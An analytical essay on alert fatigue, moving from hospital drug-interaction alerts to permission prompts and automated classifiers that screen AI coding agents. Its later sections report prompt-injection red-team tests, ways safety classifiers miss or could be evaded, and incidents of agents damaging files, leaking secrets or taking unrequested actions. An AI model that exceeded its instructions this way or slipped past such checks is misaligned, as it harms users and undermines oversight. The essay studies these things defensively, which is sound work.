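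In January 2014, Bayview similarly stopped showing interaction alerts of "intermediate" severity and kept only the "severe" ones. The share of drug orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. The next table covers only orders with a single alert, because the researchers couldn't tell which alert a doctor was answering when there were several. The table's overall rates are calculated from the researchers' counts.

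| Alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| Earlier adverse reaction | 22.1% | 26.9% |
| Drug interaction | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All single alerts | 5.8% | 8.0% |

If doctors had accepted each type of alert as often as before, the overall acceptance rate would still have risen to almost 8.0%, because interaction alerts fell from 48% to 15% of the total. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* attributes the overall rise almost entirely to better acceptance of interaction alerts, but the paper's counts don't support this.

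Even the rise for interaction alerts may reflect a change in which alerts were counted rather than in how doctors responded. The hospital's earlier records didn't separate severe alerts from intermediate ones. If there were about as many severe alerts before the change as after it, and doctors accepted 3.9% of them all along, the earlier combined rate implies that they accepted about 1.5% of the intermediate ones, which is quite plausible. The researchers acknowledge that they might have found no difference if they had been able to compare only severe alerts.

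The duplicate and allergy warnings are a better test because the hospital didn't change them. Acceptance of duplicate warnings changed by no more than half a percentage point, and acceptance of allergy warnings fell. There were too few adverse-reaction warnings to show a trend. The comparison is imperfect because some of these warnings had previously shared a window with an intermediate interaction alert and so didn't count as single alerts.

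This is evidence against the idea that fewer alerts make doctors more attentive to all those that remain. But the change may have freed very little attention. About 22,600 fewer orders triggered alerts over the five months. If doctors had been dismissing those alerts in a second each, the change saved about six hours in total, or less than half a minute for each of the roughly 900 people placing orders. Doctors also had little reason to give extra attention to duplicate warnings, because these appeared for drugs that doctors routinely reorder.

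### Pharmacists in Philadelphia

The improvement was clearer at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Its alerts multiplied after it installed a new record system in 2012, and it had two serious safety events within months. In one, overwhelmed staff overrode an important alert, and in the other, the system's initial settings lacked an alert that should have appeared. Neither event harmed anyone, according to a hospital doctor's account in Brink News' *Thwarting ‘Alert Fatigue’ in Healthcare—and Elsewhere*.

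Physicians and pharmacists reviewed the most common alerts and, in three rounds, switched off interaction alerts they considered clinically irrelevant. In *Optimization of drug–drug interaction alert rules*, Simpao, Ahumada, Desai and colleagues (2015) measured the effect using 2.4 million alerts over three years. Alerts shown to pharmacists fell from about 59 per 100 orders to 25, and those shown to prescribers fell from about 20 to 15.

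Simpao and colleagues also tracked interaction alerts that the hospital had not changed. Pharmacists overrode 93% of these before the change to other alerts and 86% afterwards. The share they didn't override doubled, from 7% to 14%, while the total number of alerts they received fell by more than half. We would expect roughly this result if pharmacists had a fixed amount of attention and spread it evenly over their alerts.

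The study had no comparison hospital, so the result could have other explanations, such as pharmacists getting used to the new system. Pharmacists chose "cancel" more often, but that doesn't show that they cancelled the right orders. The hospital's rate of serious medication safety events fell during the study, and nobody reported one involving a deactivated alert, which makes it less likely that deactivating alerts did harm.

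Pharmacists may have benefited where Bayview's doctors didn't because checking orders is a larger part of their work. Halving the alerts would save half an hour a day for someone who spends an hour on them, but only one minute for a doctor who spends two minutes dismissing them.

### What the other programmes leave open

Such comparisons of unchanged alerts are rare. The Bayview researchers cite two earlier programmes that cut alerts and found no change in the percentage accepted. That is a poor result, because removing the most-overridden alerts should raise the percentage even if doctors respond to the remaining alerts as before. Either doctors had accepted the removed alerts at least as often as the others, or they became less responsive to the ones that remained.

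Other programmes mainly show how many alerts a hospital can do without. *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems* describes a children's hospital in Tennessee that cut its interruptive interaction alerts by 40%. Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015) report in *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* that an expert panel lowered the severity level of 99 of the 201 most frequent interaction alerts at a medical centre.

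*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) reports that removing two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 alerts a month, did not significantly change what doctors prescribed. In a survey, 81% of the physicians said the volume of alerts overwhelmed them, and 55% said they dismissed alerts unread. If they had been dismissing the removed alerts unread, removing them shouldn't have changed prescribing. The result suggests that the removed alerts were useless, but not that doctors now read the remaining ones more carefully.

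It therefore remains unclear whether doctors, as opposed to pharmacists, respond better to an important alert when they see fewer unimportant ones. A hospital could find out by removing minor alerts for a random half of its doctors and comparing how the two halves respond to the same severe alerts. If doctors accept 4% of severe alerts, detecting a rise to 6% would take about 1,900 such alerts in each half, or more if some doctors receive many of them. Bayview recorded 4,461 single severe alerts in five months, so one hospital could probably run this trial within a year.

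Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, planned a stepped-wedge randomised trial of interaction alerts tailored to intensive care, in which every unit would eventually get the new alerts, in random order. *Barriers and facilitators for intensive care nurses in using clinical decision support* (2026) cites a study in which a customised intensive-care system led to fewer potentially harmful interactions and shorter stays. These outcomes matter more than clicks on alerts, but tailoring makes alerts both fewer and more relevant, so either change could have caused them.

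### Sorting alerts by severity

A hospital can rank alerts to show doctors which ones matter most instead of removing some, much as ranking helped the developer with 200 prompts. Doctors seem to want this. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), clinicians at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston said they would tolerate more false alarms and more intrusive alerts when the risk was serious, as rational inattention predicts.

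*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same database of drug interactions, only one of which tiered its alerts by severity. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the other.

However, Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* explains that the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers were a "hard stop", meaning that the doctor could not continue with the order. These made up only 0.2% of alerts. At the other hospital, the same alerts didn't interrupt the doctor at all. We therefore can't tell from the 100% figure whether labelling alerts by severity makes people read them. To test that, both groups should get equally intrusive alerts, with severity labels for only one group.

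### Making it harder to proceed

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial in which University of Pennsylvania researchers tested a nearly hard stop. When clinicians in one group tried to prescribe the anticoagulant warfarin together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients taking warfarin, the software blocked the order. Clinicians could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, pharmacists phoned clinicians to warn them about the risk, as was usual practice.

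The trial included 1,971 clinicians, but only 100 of them triggered an alert or, in the control group, would have triggered one. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of 194 alerts with the block and in 13.5% of 148 cases without it. By this measure, the block was more than four times as effective as a pharmacist's phone call, although some pharmacists may not have called within the ten minutes.

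The block also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, didn't receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The researchers found no sign in the records that any of the four suffered an infection or clot as a result. The university's ethics board still stopped the trial early, after six months according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. The board had at first questioned whether withholding the block from the control group was ethical.

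The 194 alerts in the group with the block involved only 52 patients, so about one patient in 13 had a delay. If a delay were as serious as a bleed, the block would have had to prevent more than four bleeds among those patients to do more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether it did, because nobody had reviewed the records of the patients who received both drugs.

Clinicians in both groups were meant to be warned about the same danger, but the groups differed mainly in how much effort it took to proceed. The earlier model of a single prompt can show why that matters. In this example, 1% of 10,000 prompts are dangerous, c = 1, L = 50 and λ = 10 as before, and approving any action now takes extra effort.

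| Extra effort to approve | Dangerous actions stopped | Safe actions stopped | Attention per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 of 100 | 889 | 12 s |
| 30 seconds | 97 of 100 | 1,889 | 9 s |
| More than a minute | 100 of 100 | 9,900 | 0 s |

When approving takes 30 seconds of extra effort, the person reads less carefully, stopping slightly more dangerous actions but over twice as many safe ones. Once approving takes more effort than a mistaken refusal would, they refuse everything without reading it. So a drop in approvals doesn't prove that a hard stop has helped anyone understand the danger. In a hospital, a needless refusal can also be much worse for the patient than for the doctor, who may just move on to the next task.

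The block in the trial worked best in the first three months, then steadily lost some of its effect, although the two groups still differed at the end. Clinicians may have become habituated to the alert. They may also have learned that a quick phone call got them past it, which would have made proceeding easier again.

Hard stops are safer where the blocked action is almost never urgent. At the Cleveland Clinic, doctors rarely read pop-ups about duplicate laboratory tests, according to Physician's Weekly. The clinic blocked repeat orders for more than 1,200 tests that patients don't need more than once a day. Procop and colleagues (2014) report that the block stopped 11,790 orders in two years and saved $183,586, with no reports of harm. Ordinary alerts can also work if they are nearly always right. At another large hospital, doctors complied with 54.5% of alerts about tests that a patient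 needs only once per stay.

### Letting a model choose which alerts to show

A hospital can also train a model on past alerts to predict which ones doctors will override, and stop showing those. Researchers trained such a model for duplicate-test alerts and got an AUC of 0.82, which means that given a random alert that a doctor heeded and a random one that a doctor overrode, the model ranks the heeded one higher 82% of the time. They estimated that using the model could have averted more than 1,900 alerts while allowing fewer than 200 additional duplicate tests.

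Whether this is a good trade depends on how long each interruption lasts. At ten seconds each, 1,900 alerts take about five hours of doctors' time. At the Cleveland Clinic's average saving of about $16 per blocked test, 200 tests cost about $3,100, so hiding the alerts pays off only if a doctor's time is worth nearly $600 an hour. If each interruption takes a minute, including the time doctors need to find their place again, the threshold drops to about $100 an hour. This calculation excludes the extra needle sticks for patients and any improvement in how doctors respond to other alerts.

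A high AUC also doesn't make it safe to hide every alert that a model predicts clinicians will override. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (2024) covers nearly three million alerts, of which clinicians accepted 12.3%. The best model had an AUC of 0.919 and was right 91% of the time. But always predicting an override would have been right about 88% of the time, and the model identified only 44% of the alerts that clinicians accepted. A hospital that hid every alert with a predicted override would therefore lose more than half of the alerts that clinicians act on. A more cautious cut-off would keep more of them but also hide fewer useless ones. The researchers instead used the model to suggest improvements to the alert rules.

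A model that predicted every override perfectly could still do harm. The outpatient clinicians discussed earlier overrode kidney alerts about as often as allergy alerts, but experts judged far fewer of the kidney overrides to be justified. A model that learned only from clicks would treat both types as equally useless. Hiding a kidney alert that a doctor would have ignored doesn't change that patient's care, but it makes the doctor's mistake harder to correct.

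Suppose a doctor who wrongly believes that kidney alerts never matter gets 20 of them a month and happens to read one in ten. If 7% are relevant, the doctor reads a relevant one about every seven months and has some chance of noticing the mistake. If a model hides 90% of the alerts, the doctor reads a relevant one about every six years. The hospital's override rate also falls, so nobody has much reason to investigate.

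*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) includes among the proposed remedies for alert fatigue models that learn how each prescriber responds to alerts. It reports that single-site studies have shown these models to be feasible. They could make the problem worse, because the doctors who most underrate an alert would see it least often.

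Choosing alerts by whether they would help the patient avoids this. The Philadelphia team used clinical judgment to do so. For laboratory tests, a model can predict the result instead of the doctor's response. *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests* describes models that aim to be right about 95% of the time when they predict a normal result. Predicting a test's result can be very different from predicting how a doctor will respond. In a project on a hormone test for patients with high calcium, laboratory data were enough to predict the test's result, but not whether doctors would reconsider ordering it.

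At Stanford, Liang and colleagues (2025) built *SmartAlert*, an alert that uses machine learning to target repeat tests unlikely to provide useful information. They argue that general restrictions and alerts interfere with appropriate care, so it makes sense to interrupt doctors only about tests that probably aren't needed.

A hospital that trains a model on clicks could keep showing a random 5% of the alerts it would otherwise hide, and ask pharmacists to review what happens. Pharmacists already reviewed some overrides at the teaching hospital with 38,409 very severe alerts, and recommended a change in 3.2% of those cases. Prescribers accepted 79% of the recommendations, compared with about 12% of the original alerts.

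## Approval prompts in AI agents

A coding agent's permission prompts probably concern a real danger much less often than drug alerts do. If people pay less attention to warnings when real dangers are rarer, developers would read their prompts even less than doctors read drug alerts. How much less depends on how long a prompt takes to read and what the developer stands to lose.

### When five seconds of reading pays off

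Suppose a developer can read a prompt in five seconds, recognises every danger they read about, and believes that one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous. Reading 10,000 prompts takes about 14 hours and prevents one harm, so it is worthwhile for the developer only if fixing that harm would take them more than 14 hours. Losing a week of work with no backup would meet that threshold, but losing a folder of test results would not, nor would leaking a customer's data if the developer never had to answer for it. We would therefore expect most developers to approve nearly everything, though developers who read every prompt carefully would do the same, because nearly every prompt is safe.

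Users should also become less likely to catch a dangerous prompt as harmless ones accumulate, but only slowly if they are experienced. If a developer's estimate of the danger is based on about 1,000 prompts, another 50 harmless ones should lower it by only 5%. A newcomer who initially thinks that one prompt in 50 is dangerous should halve that estimate after the same 50.

Plans should get more attention than single commands, because one reading covers everything the agent is about to do. If a plan involves 200 commands, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing harm, the plan has about a 2% chance of leading to harm. Spending a minute reading it is then worthwhile if it would reveal the danger and the harm would take more than about 50 minutes to repair. Developers also have reason to read plans because the agent may be about to build the wrong thing and waste their time.

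Finally, people who approve every prompt unread should want to turn the prompts off. At two seconds a click, 200 prompts take nearly seven minutes, and the agent sits idle if a prompt appears while the developer is away. Anyone who keeps the prompts on must have a reason, such as reading a few of them or working for an employer who forbids turning them off.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. It had earlier reported a 93% approval rate for permission prompts. The reported refusal rate may have more than halved because agents improved, because people read less, or because Anthropic counted differently.

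Users have also been getting rid of prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. According to Anthropic, 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. 62% of users had at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off.

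These broad rules don't look like a careful attempt to separate harmless commands from risky ones. A developer who only wanted to skip harmless prompts could allow `npm test` and keep the other prompts. But a developer who was going to approve every Python program unread loses no protection by allowing them all in advance.

Approval rates can't show how many dangers people miss, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and Anthropic's classifier stopped 89%. The next table is calculated from the company's totals.

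| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers were less likely to catch the commands that the classifier missed (5%) than those it stopped (15%). The share of dangerous commands they stopped also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

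Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because users chose their own mode and Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each. If the safety systems had flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 classifier sessions, about seven of the classifier sessions would have been harmful, compared with about six of the manual ones. On the other hand, classifier sessions tend to run longer without interruption, which gives the agent more opportunities to do harm.

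Outside firms tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it in response. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, trying 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models running with the classifier, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that automated review helps. In OpenAI's Codex agent, 19% of the attacks succeeded when the model had full access, and just under 6% succeeded with the company's automated reviewer.

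### Testers with nothing to lose

The testers worked in an artificial environment, so a deleted database would not have harmed them. By the logic of the 14-hour example, they had no reason to read the prompts. They knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, but they did not know that their answers to the prompts mattered. The 13.6% is therefore what we would expect from people with almost no stake, and it may be a poor guide to how developers treat prompts about their own live systems.

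Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. If they refused 3% of everything, as ordinary users do, the 5% they stopped late in a session is barely more than random refusals would have stopped. That would put them close to the no-attention region.

The decline from 17% to 5% may have occurred because testers learned that the prompts were harmless, became habituated to them, or grew tired. In the earlier example with a Shannon cost (c = 1, L = 50, λ = 10), a person catches 17% of dangers if they believe one prompt in 1,290 is dangerous, and 5% if they believe one in 1,470 is. Under the updating rule used earlier, about 185 harmless prompts would shift their belief from the first figure to the second. Learning can therefore explain a steep decline for someone who is already close to no longer reading the prompts. But laboratory participants respond less sharply than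 the Shannon formula implies, so learning probably isn't the whole explanation.

The decline may also come from comparing different people. Each session contained only one planted command, so different testers saw it early and late. Testers who click quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth prompt. If they were careless from the start, testers would catch a smaller share of the late commands even if nobody's attention had changed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the planted command at random.

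The contrast between plans and commands is also hard to interpret. Someone may reject a plan because they prefer a different database or want fewer files changed, not because they think the plan is dangerous. The 39% does show that many users will refuse the agent when they see something they dislike, rather than approving everything out of habit. To compare how well people notice danger in plans and in commands, a researcher would have to put the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in a command for others.

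Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the agent, and it reports that business customers who use the classifier complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the company has also published unfavorable results about the classifier. But independent researchers should repeat the tester study, preferably with treatments that distinguish between the possible explanations.

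One treatment could change the stakes by taking away part of testers' pay when they approve a dangerous command, ideally an amount that varies from prompt to prompt and appears on the screen. A fixed penalty for half the testers would be simpler. With 1,053 testers split into two groups, an experimenter could reliably identify a rise in the detection rate from 13.6% to about 20%.

To test learning, the experimenter could truthfully tell some testers that one prompt in 20 is dangerous and others that one in 500 is. Any decline that remained among testers who knew the odds would point to habituation or fatigue. A short break halfway through could help distinguish the two, because tired testers should recover after a rest even if the prompts still look the same.

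The experimenter could also vary the wording, showing some testers a raw command and others its effect, such as "This permanently deletes the customer database". If the plain statement raised detection from 13.6% to 60%, the main obstacle would have been the effort of working out what commands do. Every version should include some unusual but safe commands, to distinguish testers who recognise danger from those who refuse anything strange.

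### A simulated day with an assistant

An independent experiment found much higher detection under different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, while the other seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

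When participants had to approve every action, they blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they were telling the two apart. The theory predicts more attention here than in Anthropic's study because 39% of the prompts were for unrequested actions, the descriptions were in plain language, and the session took minutes. But the actions were much milder than a dangerous shell command, and participants may have approved some because they liked the idea. For example, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

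Yan's second condition is a better test of prevalence. A model approved eight of the necessary actions automatically, so participants saw only ten prompts, seven of them for unrequested actions. If people had noticed that a larger share of the prompts were for unrequested actions, they should have refused more of those actions. Instead, they approved 46% of them, compared with 40% when they saw every prompt. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but the remaining prompts may have been harder to judge. Removing safe prompts may therefore do little to improve detection unless people also learn that the remaining prompts are more likely to be for unrequested actions.

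In a third condition, participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked only about 40% of all unrequested actions, and most of the rest went ahead because a participant had approved them. Setting the rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment can't establish this. Yan recruited some extra participants only for this group, so the groups weren't fully randomised.

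These participants wanted to keep being asked for approval, while many Claude Code users write rules to avoid it. The number of prompts could explain the difference, since 18 prompts in an experiment are easy to tolerate, but a developer may face hundreds in a day.

### What practitioners say they read

Professional developers describe themselves as much more attentive than Anthropic's testers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then ran a survey. Of the 107 people who answered its questions about permissions, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permission requests, and 25.2% said their attention was limited or had declined.

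The other answers suggest that the 70.1% figure is too high. Only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. About a third said they skimmed them, a third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved by default. Respondents volunteered for a survey about AI agents, so they may care more about permissions than most users do. People also tend to overestimate how careful they are.

However, the answers can all be honest if people pay close attention to some requests and hardly any to others. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they checked a request more carefully when it involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when it was unexpected. Some were more careful at work than on personal projects. Rational inattention predicts this selectivity, which wouldn't occur if people had grown equally numb to all prompts.

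The interviews are also consistent with the idea that attention is harder to spare in some situations than in others. One developer described skipping review entirely with three hours left before a deadline. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. A third became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents, as you would expect of someone who had just learned that danger was more common than they thought. But a developer who at first worried about permissions and later "stopped caring" because the requests looked similar could equally have learned something or become habituated.

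Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. Suppose a tool stops prompting for deletions after someone approves 40 in a row. Those approvals are useful evidence of what the person wants if they read all 40 prompts, but if they were rushing to finish before lunch, the tool has based a permanent rule on careless approvals.

### Commands and their effects

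The 14-hour example assumes that a reader will spot the danger. If the prompt's text reveals only half of all dangers, the harm has to exceed 28 hours before reading is worthwhile. If it reveals none, reading is useless however large the harm.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of AI agents damaging, losing or leaking files. In some of them, the approval prompt did not show the danger. Suppose a project depends on a malicious package and the agent asks to run `cargo build`, a routine command that compiles a program. The package could then read the user's private login key, but the prompt would show only the build command. The user would have to inspect the package to find the danger. If each inspection took ten minutes and one build in 10,000 were dangerous, inspecting would be worthwhile only if the harm were equivalent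 to losing more than about 1,700 hours of the user's time.

In 31 of the reports, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to make a good decision. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval. At least one of these problems was a factor in 105 reports. Mistakes by the model and weak protections in the software around it were involved more often, so more careful reading by users would not alone have prevented most of the damage.

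We can't estimate from these numbers how common such damage is. People are more likely to post about an erased home directory than about a command they refused, and 83 of the reports described a weakness that hadn't yet harmed anyone. But missing a danger can do lasting harm. Among the cases where recovery was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. For those users, a limit of 14 hours may have greatly underestimated what they had to lose.

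A prompt can also offer the user a rule that is too broad. Zhong and colleagues show a case where Codex asked to run a long script, with several checks, to replace one word in a file. The user could choose not to be asked again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Accepting would also permit later edits to quite different files, which could let a serious mistake through.

### What each design changes

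Designers can reduce this burden in several ways, which affect different parts of the calculation. Wang, Li and Tian survey many of them in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). They note that summaries of file changes and plans give users the richest information, while the most common prompt, a raw one-line command, gives the least. The next table applies the 14-hour example to some designs, assuming that a reader always recognises the danger.

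| Design | What changes | Harm above which reading pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every command | Nothing | 14 hours |
| Remove 90% of prompts, all of them safe | Danger is ten times as common | 83 minutes |
| Review 200 commands together in one minute | One reading covers 200 chances of danger | 50 minutes |
| State the effect so that reading takes one second | Reading takes less effort | 2.8 hours |
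| Add undo or a sandbox | A missed danger does less harm | 14 hours, but fewer harms are that large |
| Ask only about actions a classifier flags | Danger is about 200 times as common | 4 minutes |
| Ask about actions a classifier has cleared | Danger is about a sixth as common | 81 hours |

Sending fewer prompts works only if the removed prompts were for safe commands. A designer could exempt commands that can't change anything, as Claude Code already does for many. The users' own rules for Python remove prompts for safe and dangerous commands alike, so the remaining prompts are no more worth reading than before.

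Reviewing a plan has a similar weakness, because the plan describes what the agent intends to do. It won't mention a malicious package that the agent hasn't discovered, and the agent may later depart from it. Reviewing the finished changes catches more of these surprises, but only helps if the user can still reverse the changes.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets the user see and undo an agent's effects. It holds the agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and it prompts the user for permission when a program tries to open a sensitive file, whatever command started the program. In the `cargo build` example, the user would see a request to read the login key, which is much easier to judge than the build command.

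YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged files. When Claude Code could see the changes, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS averaged 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone and 0.4 for Codex. However, a program that always clicked "allow" stood in for the user, so the test shows that people would face fewer interruptions than with Claude Code alone, but not that they would make better decisions. Someone who accepts every prompt without reading it might do the same with the final list of changes.

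Being able to undo an action lowers the stakes of approving it, so users with undo have good reason to read approval prompts less carefully. That is fine when the risk is an overwritten file, but undo can't reverse the leak of a password. Leaks of secrets accounted for 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the file-damage reports. Designers who add undo should therefore keep approval prompts for actions that send information out.

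A sandbox limits the damage a command can do by confining it to certain files or blocking its network access. But it can also block legitimate work, such as running a project's tests. The agent then asks to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests of this kind push users to turn the sandbox off. Such a request may be a poor sign of danger, since harmless commands also need files outside the sandbox.

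### Automated screening and the user's beliefs

Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to check some of an agent's actions. Reading files and editing them within the project usually go ahead without a check. For other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, a quick first pass stops anything suspicious, and a slower second pass decides whether the suspicion was justified. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

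In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions by its employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. At these rates, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangers in the opening example of 10,000 prompts and block 40 safe actions. The imagined careful reader also stopped eight, but blocked 100 safe actions and spent 28 hours reading.

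The classifier is a large improvement for someone like the typical tester. Testers let through 86% of the planted commands, compared with 11% for the classifier, so an agent would have to propose nearly eight times as many dangerous actions for the classifier to let through as many as the testers did. Anthropic calls the change "arguably a regression" for a developer who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, where many users will never have reviewed a shell command.

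Screening also changes what users believe about the actions they see. If it stops most dangers, they are right to think that whatever gets through is safer. They may then give the agent riskier jobs or stop checking its finished work, either of which could offset some of the improvement. *Human and Machine* likewise found in theory that a machine that blocked many dangerous items could lead a person to miss more of the rest.

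The greater risk is that users will apply this low estimate to the wrong prompts. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Repeated blocks are a reason to suspect that something has gone wrong, but someone who hasn't seen a prompt for weeks may assume that this one is as harmless as the hundreds they used to approve. The table's four-minute figure applies only if users know that repeated blocks are a warning sign, so the prompt should include the reason it appeared and, if possible, how often such prompts involve a real danger.

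Users can also shift their attention from prompts to other kinds of checking. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may be watching for trouble instead of reading each request, which could be a better use of their time. But an interruption may come too late to stop an action that can't be undone, and some interruptions probably just correct routine coding mistakes.

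### The case for keeping prompts

Users know what they meant, and a classifier can't look that up. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The user could settle the question in a second. Prompts are therefore most useful when the action is serious and the instructions are ambiguous, even if a classifier handles everything else.

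Automated checks can also fail in the same way for everyone. Yan cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. An attacker who finds wording that gets past a popular classifier can use it against thousands of people. Human reviewers are less predictable, and even if each catches only one attack in ten, someone will probably notice and report it soon. That report protects the others, a benefit the 14-hour calculation leaves out because it counts only the reader's own loss.

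In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers should make people better at supervising agents instead of accepting poor supervision. In their view, long use of automation weakens the skills and awareness that supervision requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on studies of other automated systems and early findings about generative AI, but haven't shown that answering permission prompts has this effect. If they are right, a person who has stopped reviewing commands will be less able to step in when the classifier fails.

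They also point out that careless approvals can affect future agents, because developers often train and evaluate models using people's reactions. If a tired user approves a confident, oversimplified plan and the company records that approval as a success, training may produce more plans that are easy to approve without thinking. The company could avoid this by using only approvals from people it has reason to believe were paying attention.

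Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including reviewing related actions in batches, asking people for their own judgment before they see the agent's, and requiring explicit checks for consequential actions. These take time, so they suit a few serious decisions better than every command. They also cite evidence that people may dislike systems that stop them from relying too heavily on AI. A developer who finds the checks tedious can usually switch to bypass mode, which leaves less protection than before.

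They also suggest planting known errors to see whether people catch them. This would give a company the detection rate that approval logs can't provide, and it could give people a reason to read the prompts. For example, a developer might need five seconds to read a prompt and face ten minutes of retraining for missing a planted command. Reading would then be worth the time if the company planted a command in at least one of every 120 prompts. At one in 1,000, skipping the prompts and occasionally retraining would take less time than reading every prompt.

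## High-volume safety review queues

Some people check flagged items as their job, whereas a developer who skips a permission prompt gets back to other work sooner. Security analysts read alerts about possible break-ins, officials read banks' reports of suspicious payments, and an AI company can hire people to read outputs that a classifier has flagged as possibly harmful. The reviewer either clears each item in the queue or stops it, for instance by blocking an output or passing the item to an investigator.

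### When reviewing is the job

A review queue usually contains a larger share of real dangers than a stream of permission prompts, because a filter has already selected its items. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are dangerous, and a classifier flags 8 of those and 1% of the safe ones. The queue then holds about 108 items, of which 7.4% are dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all outputs. Reading each item is much more worthwhile at the higher rate, if reviewers know what the rate is.

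Reviewers may misjudge how cautious they are because they often never learn the outcomes of their decisions. If a reviewer clears a harmful output, the harm may reach a stranger months later, but investigators can easily send back items that a reviewer stopped for no good reason. A reviewer who stops 40 dangerous items and 60 safe ones, and misses another 34 dangerous ones, may hear only about the 60 safe ones. They would then wrongly conclude that they are too cautious.

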